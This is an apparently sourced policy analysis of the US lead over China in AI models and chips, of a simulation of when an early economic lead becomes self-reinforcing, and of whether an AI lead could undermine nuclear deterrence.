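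New models come out in jumps, so a lag can rarely be measured exactly. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored slightly above the eight-month-old GPT-5 on Epoch's index but below Google's five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that counting from the release of the model that scored just below overestimates the lag, while counting from the one just above underestimates it, and prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's best models and compare the lines.

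The choice of tests can matter even more. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, scored 53. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment, used these scores to put the gap at less than two months. But on Epoch's index, Opus 4.6 leads Kimi K2.6 by nearly four points, or about three months of progress.

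### The American lead over China

Epoch's scores show how long Chinese companies took to beat some of OpenAI's main models.

| OpenAI model | Released | First Chinese model with a higher score | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3 (July version) | July 2025 | 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 months |
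| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8 months |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so any of these lags could be off by a few months. The longest lag Epoch found was 14 months, probably after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. China therefore seems to have narrowed the gap quickly until early 2025, then lost ground for about a year.

China regained some ground in June 2026, when the company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking it was only about four months behind.

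Before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, American officials and AI companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of GPT-5.5, which was 12 weeks old. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six.

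The American lead may be growing again. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put China's possible lag at up to nine months and mentioned export controls, China's still-maturing chip systems and a crackdown on distillation.

### Why the gap can look smaller than it is

Kimi K3 did very well on some tests and badly on others. The Decoder reported that it came first in a ranking based on which model's web pages people prefer, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But it solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent.

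Kimi K3 was also well behind the best American models in hacking. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 turned none into such attacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

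Companies can also choose the tests that suit them. DeepSeek V4 looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek published. CAISI's estimate was eight months, partly because it used private tests, which a company cannot train its model to pass, and committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Opus 4.7, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

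News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is hard to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). That same month, CAISI measured the gap at eight months. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's April figure was lower.

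The gap between two models' scores shrinks when a test is too easy for both. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a school mathematics competition and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On the private software test, which is much harder, they scored 42 and 80. Averaging in enough easy tests would make almost any two good models look equal.

One model may also be more useful than another with the same scores. In another comment in the forum discussion about Kimi K2.6, a user called the difference between Kimi and Opus as coding agents "massive", but said this was only an impression. Mowshowitz suspected that Kimi K3 was less useful in practice than its scores suggested. He noted that it got those scores at maximum effort, where it typically uses far more tokens than the leading American models do on similar tasks.

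The public scores leave out models that companies keep to themselves. CAISI found that Anthropic's withheld Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on a test of building cyberattacks, while GPT-5.5 scored 41 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant model is the best one a company can use in its own research, released or not. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, their real lead is longer than the published figures.

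### Open and closed models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its owner's computers. The lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones therefore measures how long a capability remains exclusive. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that this lead has averaged four months since January 2026. Epoch's estimate in October 2025 was three months.

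Epoch's estimate of four months may be too low. Epoch also gives the average gap as eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months. Seven months would also fit better with the estimates for China, since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Any country can download an open-weight model, including countries with no AI company of their own. If open-weight models matched the leader's best model after four to seven months, its rivals would not have to develop an equivalent themselves, though they would still need enough chips to run it.

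### Leads between American companies

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's best public model scored 159.4 on Epoch's index. Google's scored 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. At 14 points of progress a year, the other companies were two to four months behind OpenAI, though the margins of error were wider than the gaps between the scores.

The lead had also changed hands repeatedly. Google took the top score in November 2025, OpenAI took it in December, Google regained it on 19 February, and OpenAI regained it two weeks later.

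The route Davidson considers most likely for a single company to outgrow the world starts with a six-month lead. According to Epoch's figures for the spring, no American company had a lead that long over its nearest competitor, though the US as a whole may have one over China.

### Chips

The American lead in chips is larger and more secure. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

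The US has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. At that pace, a sevenfold gap equals about two years of growth.

China's own factories are even further behind. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

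China partly makes up for this with foreign chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. Legal imports could add far more. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

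### Electricity, robots and factories

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the US. This matters for the growth argument because, on Binder's figures, the US would need four to five years after full automation to double its supply, and would still generate less than China does today.

China is also ahead in robots, according to the Stanford report. In 2024 its factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. China accounts for more than a quarter of world manufacturing, compared with about a sixth for the US. JPMorganChase describes the US as committed to "exquisite systems, intangibles, and services" and China as committed to practical, manufactured things.

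If the US and China got AGI on the same day, China could put it to work in more factories and would have more of the machines and skilled workers needed to build the first generation of robots. In Davidson's calculations, the US starts with a larger share of world output than China, but he measures output in dollars, so it includes services such as law and banking that don't help build robots.

It is unclear how many months of American lead in AI would cancel this advantage. If industrial output doubled once a year, a country that started with half as much industry would need to begin a year earlier to draw level. The American lead in models is less than a year. The US could still win if its chips let it run far more AI, or if better designs made its factories much more productive.

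### What happens when AI does the research

Chinese models have stayed within about seven months of American ones, even though China is about two years behind in computing power. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* attributes the American lead to a roughly tenfold advantage in computing power. If so, that advantage has given the US a surprisingly short lead. As the previous section described, Chinese companies have good researchers, use their chips efficiently and learn from American models.

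Good human researchers would matter less once AI did most of the research. The US could then use its extra chips to run several times as many AI researchers as China, and its companies would get each new generation first. In the earlier example, a rival that started six months late with half the leader's computing power finished 26 months behind. China has much less than half of the US's computing power. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", not money.

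If progress sped up, a lead of the same number of months would mean a larger gap in capability. Mowshowitz thinks progress is already speeding up. He wrote of Kimi K3 that China was fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now".

Several things could still close the gap. The US could sell China more chips, or Chinese companies could steal or copy software that American AI writes. More efficient methods could make chips less important. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts American companies, which spend heavily on computing power, with leaner Chinese ones, and says it is too early to know which approach works better.

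China's prospects improve after 2030. Epoch thinks China probably won't have its own advanced chip-printing machines before then, and Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuits in its AI chips that year to make up for their larger transistors. If Chinese factories could then make enough good chips, China would have more electricity than the US to run them. The American lead is therefore likely to grow if AI takes over research in the next few years, but could disappear if that doesn't happen until the mid-2030s.

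## A simulation of when an early economic lead lasts

A country that is ahead in AI may find it easier to get further ahead, but others can catch up by copying and investing. Davidson's toy equation leaves out this catching up. In his RAND report, Sytsma includes both effects and works out which would be stronger. He models two blocs, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can already do every job.

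### Three gaps that affect one another

Sytsma's three gaps are in technology (how productive it makes each unit of human or AI labour), deployment (the use of AI) and hardware. He measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader and the follower, so 0 means the blocs are level, 0.69 is a twofold lead and 4.6 is a hundredfold lead.

If Δx, Δz and Δh are the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and Δy is the gap in income per person, the equations are

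d(Δx)/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

d(Δh)/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The technology gap grows when the leader uses AI more widely than the follower and learns more from that use. A bloc can learn only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. The deployment gap grows until the leader runs short of hardware, because better AI is worth using in more places. The hardware gap grows because a richer bloc can afford more chips and power stations.

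| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's extra yearly gains in technology, deployment and hardware during its head start | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How the deployment gap affects its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How the hardware gap affects its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
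| β | How much using AI more widely improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much higher income increases investment in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A negative λ means a gap tends to close. At −0.14, the gap would halve about every five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λ means the gap tends to widen on its own, which Sytsma allows only for technology, where better AI might help the leader build still better AI.

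Some of the ranges are based on history. The range for λz comes from smartphone adoption, which took four years to rise from 10 to 50 per cent, and the range for λh comes from how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The highest value of μ represents a wartime effort, with a tenth of output going into AI hardware each year. β and ρ have no precedent, so Sytsma tries values ranging from no effect to a very strong one.

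Income also depends on machines and buildings. With what Sytsma calls fast capital, investors supply these as soon as the leader's technology can use them, and the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap. With slow capital, only 70 per cent of that sum appears at once. The rest follows over several years as the leader saves and invests.

### When a gap widens by itself

After the head start, φ, ξ and ψ fade to zero, and the other parameters determine what happens to the gap. If λx is positive, the gap always widens. If λx is negative, the follower tends to catch up in technology, but the gap can still widen through a feedback loop between technology and the rest of the economy.

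When hardware is plentiful, better technology leads to wider use of AI, and wider use improves the technology. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. Suppose the deployment gap has settled where the push from better technology, ρ·Δx, exactly offsets the follower's catching up, −λz·Δz. The deployment gap is then ρ/(−λz) times the technology gap. Putting this into the first equation shows that the technology gap grows if

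βρ > λx·λz

Both λs are negative, so their product is positive. The left side measures the strength of the flywheel, and the right side measures how strongly the follower catches up.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use more AI only by building more hardware, which it pays for out of its higher income. With fast capital, the gap then widens if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The leader's reinvestment strengthens the loop on the left side and, on the right, offsets part of the follower's catch-up in hardware. Sytsma calls the result a hardware moat, because a shortage that limits both blocs can still favour the one with more money to overcome it.

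The same two countries can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In Sytsma's "stable gap" example, each λ is −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.08 and λx·λz is only 0.0225, so the gap widens. With scarce hardware, βμ is 0.010 and λx(λh + μ) is 0.015, so the gap stays bounded. It shrinks, but it would take about 32 years to halve, so the follower would still be well behind after two decades.

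In this example, the leader's deployment would soon outgrow its hardware, and the shortage would stop the gap from widening. But in another of Sytsma's examples, the gap widens whether hardware is plentiful (0.81 against 0.04) or scarce (0.09 against 0.02). In that example, each λ is −0.2, β and ρ are both 0.9, and μ is 0.1.

Slow capital complicates the scarce-hardware condition. When hardware is plentiful, slow capital only delays the growth of the income gap, because the technology gap keeps widening however long the leader takes to build its factories.

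### What happened in 4,000 runs

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each parameter at random from its range. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, with either fast or slow capital, and ran each of the eight combinations 500 times. Each run simulated 20 years.

A head start here means a period in which the leader gains an extra advantage each year for reasons outside the model, such as better laboratories or lighter regulation. If φ is 0.5, a one-year head start makes the leader's technology about 65 per cent better than the follower's. At the highest value of φ, a two-year head start makes it about seven times as good. A head start is different from lead time, so America's lead of about seven months in AI models does not correspond to the six-month row in the table below.

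| Head start | Gap closes (fast capital) | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold (fast capital) | Gap reaches 100-fold (fast capital) | Gap reaches 100-fold (slow capital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The gap closed in about a fifth of runs, whatever the head start. With slow capital, the share ranged from 20.0 to 23.6 per cent, and with only 500 runs in each group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The main effect of a longer head start was that more runs ended with a hundredfold gap and fewer fell in the middle column.

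If the leader had a hundred times the follower's income and put a tenth of it into hardware, the follower would have to spend ten years of its entire income to match one year of the leader's spending. To open a hundredfold gap in 20 years from a level start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. American output per person is already about three times China's, so the US would need to grow about 19 points a year faster.

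In runs where the gap widened without reaching 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only 30 per cent higher than the follower's after 20 years. Sytsma still counts these runs as a decisive economic advantage because the gap would go on widening, but a government could easily tolerate a rival that was 30 per cent richer.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 per cent, had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx). These runs took about ten years on average to reach the gap, though some took only three, according to Sytsma's summary of the report. The hardware loop produced 80 of the other 82, and the flywheel alone produced two. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap alone because the leader usually runs short of hardware first. Without self-reinforcing technology, the typical run took about 14 and a half years.

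Sytsma is generous in labelling every run with a positive λx an intelligence explosion. At a λx of 0.01, a technology gap measured on the logarithmic scale would take 69 years to double without the other loops. Those loops also operate in these runs, so the 96 per cent is the share in which self-reinforcing technology was present, though not necessarily the only cause.

### If the follower acts at a fivefold gap

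Sytsma then reran the simulations that had reached a 100-fold gap, this time letting the follower intervene once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and its expansion of hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented the gap from reaching 100-fold by year 20.

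| Follower's policy | Strength | Prevented with self-reinforcing technology | Prevented without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

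When strong denial did not prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if technology was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it was not. Sytsma's explanation is that the policies mostly weaken the feedback loops through deployment and hardware, which does little if better AI is already speeding up the leader's research.

But the result also depends on the size of the cut he called "strong" denial. It lowers λx by only 0.06, although λx can be as high as 0.50. That would make λx negative in only about one in eight of the runs where it started positive, while a cut of 0.30 would do so in three-fifths of them. The simulation therefore shows that a small cut rarely stops a strong feedback. It gives little reason to think that denial could never work against an intelligence explosion, because nobody knows how far real export controls would lower λx.

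The follower could also lower λx by copying the leader faster. The equations contain only the gaps between the blocs, so slowing the leader and speeding up the follower have the same effect. CNAS recommends that the US prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. If this lowered λx by 0.06, it would help as much as that part of strong denial.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, and that a weak policy begun early can beat a strong one begun late. His results support this only in part. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25 per cent of the time when it began early, compared with 11.5 per cent when it began at a fivefold gap. Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and going from weak to strong denial at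 a fivefold gap tripled the success rate.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

About half of the 4,000 runs ended with a hundredfold gap. That share depends on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so it is not an estimate of the chance that an early leader would end up 100 times as rich as its rival. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the draws were positive, and in all of those the gap was bound to widen. With a range of −0.50 to 0.30, only about three-eighths would have been positive.

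Roughly 2,500 runs had self-reinforcing technology, and 78 per cent of them reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, between 5 and 6 per cent reached a hundredfold gap, and the gap closed in more than half. Someone who thought there was a 20 per cent chance of self-reinforcing technology, and accepted all the other ranges, would get about a 20 per cent chance of a hundredfold gap.

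In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that for AI progress to reinforce itself and accelerate without more chips or people, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, though they think it is rising. Even if it passed 15 per cent, λx could still be negative, because the follower might copy faster than the leader's research sped up.

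Sytsma may also underestimate how fast followers can copy. At his lowest λx, a technology gap shrinks by about 26 per cent a year if nothing else affects it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that starts six months behind and gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. Copying closes about a tenth of the gap every month, or more than 70 per cent in a year. Copying that fast would close the gap in the stable-gap example even if hardware were plentiful. But this rate follows from Gan's assumption that the follower would take 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped, not from a measurement.

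The upper limit of 0.50 has a more basic problem. Sytsma starts from an estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. He assumes that automating research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed would remain as a gap after the follower had copied what it could. The result is

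0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

This number is how much the technology gap would grow each year while only the leader had automated research. A positive λx means that a larger gap grows faster, which this number does not measure. The number therefore fits φ, the temporary boost, better than λx, which lasts for the whole 20 years. A follower that automated its own research six months later would get the same fourfold speed-up, and the leader's extra growth from this source would stop. A larger gap could still grow faster after that if the more advanced AI kept making faster progress, but this calculation does not show how strong that effect would be.

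### Constant feedback and a world of two blocs

The model's feedback loops never weaken. At a λx of 0.50, a hundredfold lead in technology would become a nearly 2,000-fold lead within a year, even without the other loops. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up got easier as the gap grew, fewer runs would diverge, and the gap would level off at a very large size instead of growing forever.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI research is likely to speed up in spurts, because AI will get good at improving some parts of training before others, and the slower parts will then hold back progress. The frictions that Chan and colleagues list could also weaken the loop. A positive λx might therefore last two years instead of 20.

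AI could also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate these abilities because AI can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, while results in many other jobs are slow or hard to judge. Sytsma uses a single measure of technology for both, so in his model an explosion in research always raises income.

Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, with each unit of AI labour worth between 1 and 16 human workers. If people remained necessary for some tasks, using more AI would add less to output and the income gap would grow more slowly. He found that this would not necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage. But he did not rerun the simulations for this case, so his results don't show how many of the hundredfold gaps would disappear.

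The loop that turns income into hardware is less speculative. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies already use revenue from their products to buy more chips. But investors currently fund most of these companies' spending because they expect future profits. A follower backed by patient investors or a determined government could therefore spend more on hardware than its income alone would allow, which would weaken the leader's moat.

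In the model, the follower has no allies and cannot go to war, the blocs do not trade goods, and the leader never loses control of its AI. Sytsma stresses that he is modelling income, not military or political power. If there were a third bloc, the two followers could pool their hardware or share what they copied, and a leader that could pull away from either one alone might not pull away from both together.

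### What a longer head start changes

Neither condition for a widening gap includes the length of the head start. As long as the feedbacks stay constant, a longer head start makes the gap larger but does not change whether it eventually grows or shrinks. This result does not depend on how Sytsma chose his ranges.

Suppose the leader and follower differ only in technology, and the leader gains 0.5 a year in log terms during its head start. A three-month head start gives it a 13 per cent lead, and a two-year head start makes its technology 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If λx is then 0.25, the smaller lead takes about 14 years to become hundredfold, and the larger takes about six. If λx is −0.15, the larger lead shrinks to 5 per cent after 20 years and the smaller to less than 1 per cent.

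A head start eight times as long therefore saves the leader about eight years if the gap is self-reinforcing, but brings very little lasting gain if it is not. This is why the gap closed in nearly the same share of runs whether the head start was 3 months or 24. The result follows from the equations in Sytsma's model and is not a finding about real economies.

A real economy could behave differently from the simulated one if a feedback loop started only once the lead reached a certain size. In Davidson's argument, the threshold is half of world output, because a country with less cannot safely cut itself off from everyone else. If a three-month head start left the US just short of half and a two-year head start took it past half, the longer head start could determine whether the US outgrew the world at all.

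## Whether a lead would defeat a nuclear-armed rival

A nuclear-armed rival would still have its warheads after the leader outgrew it. To dominate that rival, the leader would have to use its AI to build weapons that prevented retaliation, and build them before the rival had equally capable AI.

### Decades of weapons research in a few years

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and argues that this could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technical lead is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the US-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes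 this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided bombs, sensors, tank sights and early stealth aircraft.

The US leads China in AI models by about seven months. Military research would have to run 34 to 51 times as fast as normal for a lead that short to match the coalition's advantage.

The coalition had also already built its more advanced weapons and trained people to use them, and it had more than five months to move them to the Gulf. A leader in AI would at first have only designs, and its rival would have nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not.

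### Two tiers of military advantage

Superintelligence could let its owner win conventional wars with better drones, missiles and hacking. A much greater advantage, which some writers call a strategic monopoly, would also end nuclear deterrence. A state that could disable every other nuclear arsenal would soon be the only nuclear power, and Lawfare suggests that it might demand tribute from other states.

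In his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon accepts that the lower tier is possible. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he expects such gains only in places that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. He guesses that once both sides had AGI, it would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross ground in the open.

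The boundary between the tiers may be less secure than this suggests. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that an attacker with a drone swarm might bet that a nuclear power would not use its nuclear weapons. He is unsure whether a democracy would use them against drones, even if the drones had a good chance of conquering it. He also suggests that an attacker could use AI surveillance and propaganda to take over a country without giving it a clear moment to retaliate.

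### Outgrown but still armed

Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. The larger economy could build the larger army, so economic size mattered a great deal. With nuclear missiles, a country can destroy the cities without defeating the army first. A small country that can hit a rival's cities with a few missiles can therefore defend itself without matching that rival's economic output.

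North Korea already faces a larger economic gap than the growth argument requires. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that the US and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's output. A leader with 99 per cent of world output would have only 99 times as much as everyone else combined. Yet the US and South Korea have little ability to force North Korea to do anything it strongly opposes.

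Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where size and strength usually win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much poorer. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a rival's territory and government, but probably not its share of world output, because few would believe a threat to start a nuclear war to stop another country from building factories. They do little to stop a leader from outgrowing a rival, though they limit what the leader can do to the rival afterwards.

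### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. Silos are fixed, so the hard part is finding the submarines and trucks that carry missiles.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar hardly penetrates seawater. Navies have to listen for them, but they are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and underwater drones. An attacker would still have to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

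The rival could respond by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines as decoys, or keeping its real submarines in defended waters near home. Fearon relays a suggestion that the US, Russia and China could even put their submarines in large lakes. The US had a temporary advantage of this kind from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But its tracking was never good enough for a splendid first strike.

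A network of ocean sensors would take years to build. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), considers a case where AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The US would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class submarines, and the science would be 50 years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's life. This is a good reason to doubt any 20-year forecast, though the attacker would still have to put the sensors in the sea.

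Mobile launchers, which Russia and China use, are probably more vulnerable. The US already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI could search this material quickly and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to hit. Since the data already exist, the improvement might need little new hardware, and the rival might not know about it.

Many of the countermeasures are simple. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, mentions dummy launchers and netting over roads. Crews can also move at night, hide in tunnels or drive faster, though faster driving would make accidents with nuclear weapons more likely. A rival could do most of this in weeks or months without advanced AI.

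### Missile defence

An attacker with missile defence would not need to destroy every enemy weapon before launch, because it could shoot some down in flight. Defending the US against Russia or China would mean tracking and hitting perhaps hundreds of missiles, travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, in less than 30 minutes. AI could help to predict their paths and tell real warheads from decoys.

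Aschenbrenner points to Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, when defenders stopped about 99 per cent of some 300 missiles and drones. But many were slow drones, and Israel is a small country. Even stopping 99 per cent would not be enough against a large nuclear arsenal, since ten out of 1,000 warheads would get through.

The attacker can usually add missiles and decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. It can also avoid the defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because of American missile defence. Fearon argues that if missiles stopped working, states would try to smuggle weapons into each other's territory in advance. The leading state would have to detect those weapons too, and it could never be sure it had found them all.

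Building a national missile defence would take much longer than a lead of a few months. According to Winter-Levy, the US is considering a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. That is less than 1 per cent of American output a year, so a leader that had outgrown the world could easily afford it. Robots might build the interceptors much faster, but rivals would see the factories and launches and could start on countermeasures before the system was ready.

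### Disrupting command networks

A leader might instead use a cyberattack to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the rival's forces. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and a cyberattack needs no new factories. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider this the most plausible way for AI to weaken a second strike. It is also the hardest to assess, because both the attacks and the defences are secret.

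Nuclear states have prepared for the loss of their commanders. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

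A cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons before the rival recovered. The attacker might need access to the rival's networks for months to have the attack ready, and discovery could start a war. That risk would also keep it from testing the attack on the real networks. A state that expected such attacks could separate more of its systems from outside networks, or keep backup codes on paper. Replacing an entire command system would take years, but some of these precautions would be much quicker.

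### Whether a 95 per cent success would be enough

A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a rival's arsenal of 600 warheads would still leave 30. 80,000 Hours (2026) concludes in its summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* that most leaders would not take that risk.

Destroying every weapon is much harder than destroying any one of them. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would destroy all ten only 60 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance against each of 100 mobile launchers, it would destroy all of them only 37 per cent of the time. In practice the chances would not be independent, since one unexpected decoy could fool every sensor.

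*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worth the risk. If π is the probability of complete success, D the damage from retaliation, I the cost of the attack and V the value of winning, an attacker interested only in the average result would strike if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose I is small enough to ignore. With even odds, the benefit of winning must exceed the harm from retaliation. With a 95 per cent chance of complete success, the benefit need only exceed a nineteenth of that harm. A leader who thought that winning meant permanent control of the world might therefore be tempted. For most governments, though, losing several large cities would be far more than 19 times as bad as victory would be good, particularly if they were already secure.

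*Strategic Preemption* argues that a race to AGI differs from a nuclear standoff because the winner would dominate its rival in every field and face no second strike. But it assumes the winner would have this advantage, which Fearon denies.

The attacker would also have trouble estimating π, the chance of success. It could never rehearse the whole operation, and its simulations would depend on what it knew about the rival's secrets. Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate π reliably when thousands of uncertain steps all have to work. He cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data could be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go as far as Geist, but he and Lalwani doubt that a president would launch hundreds of nuclear weapons because an AI rated success as certain.

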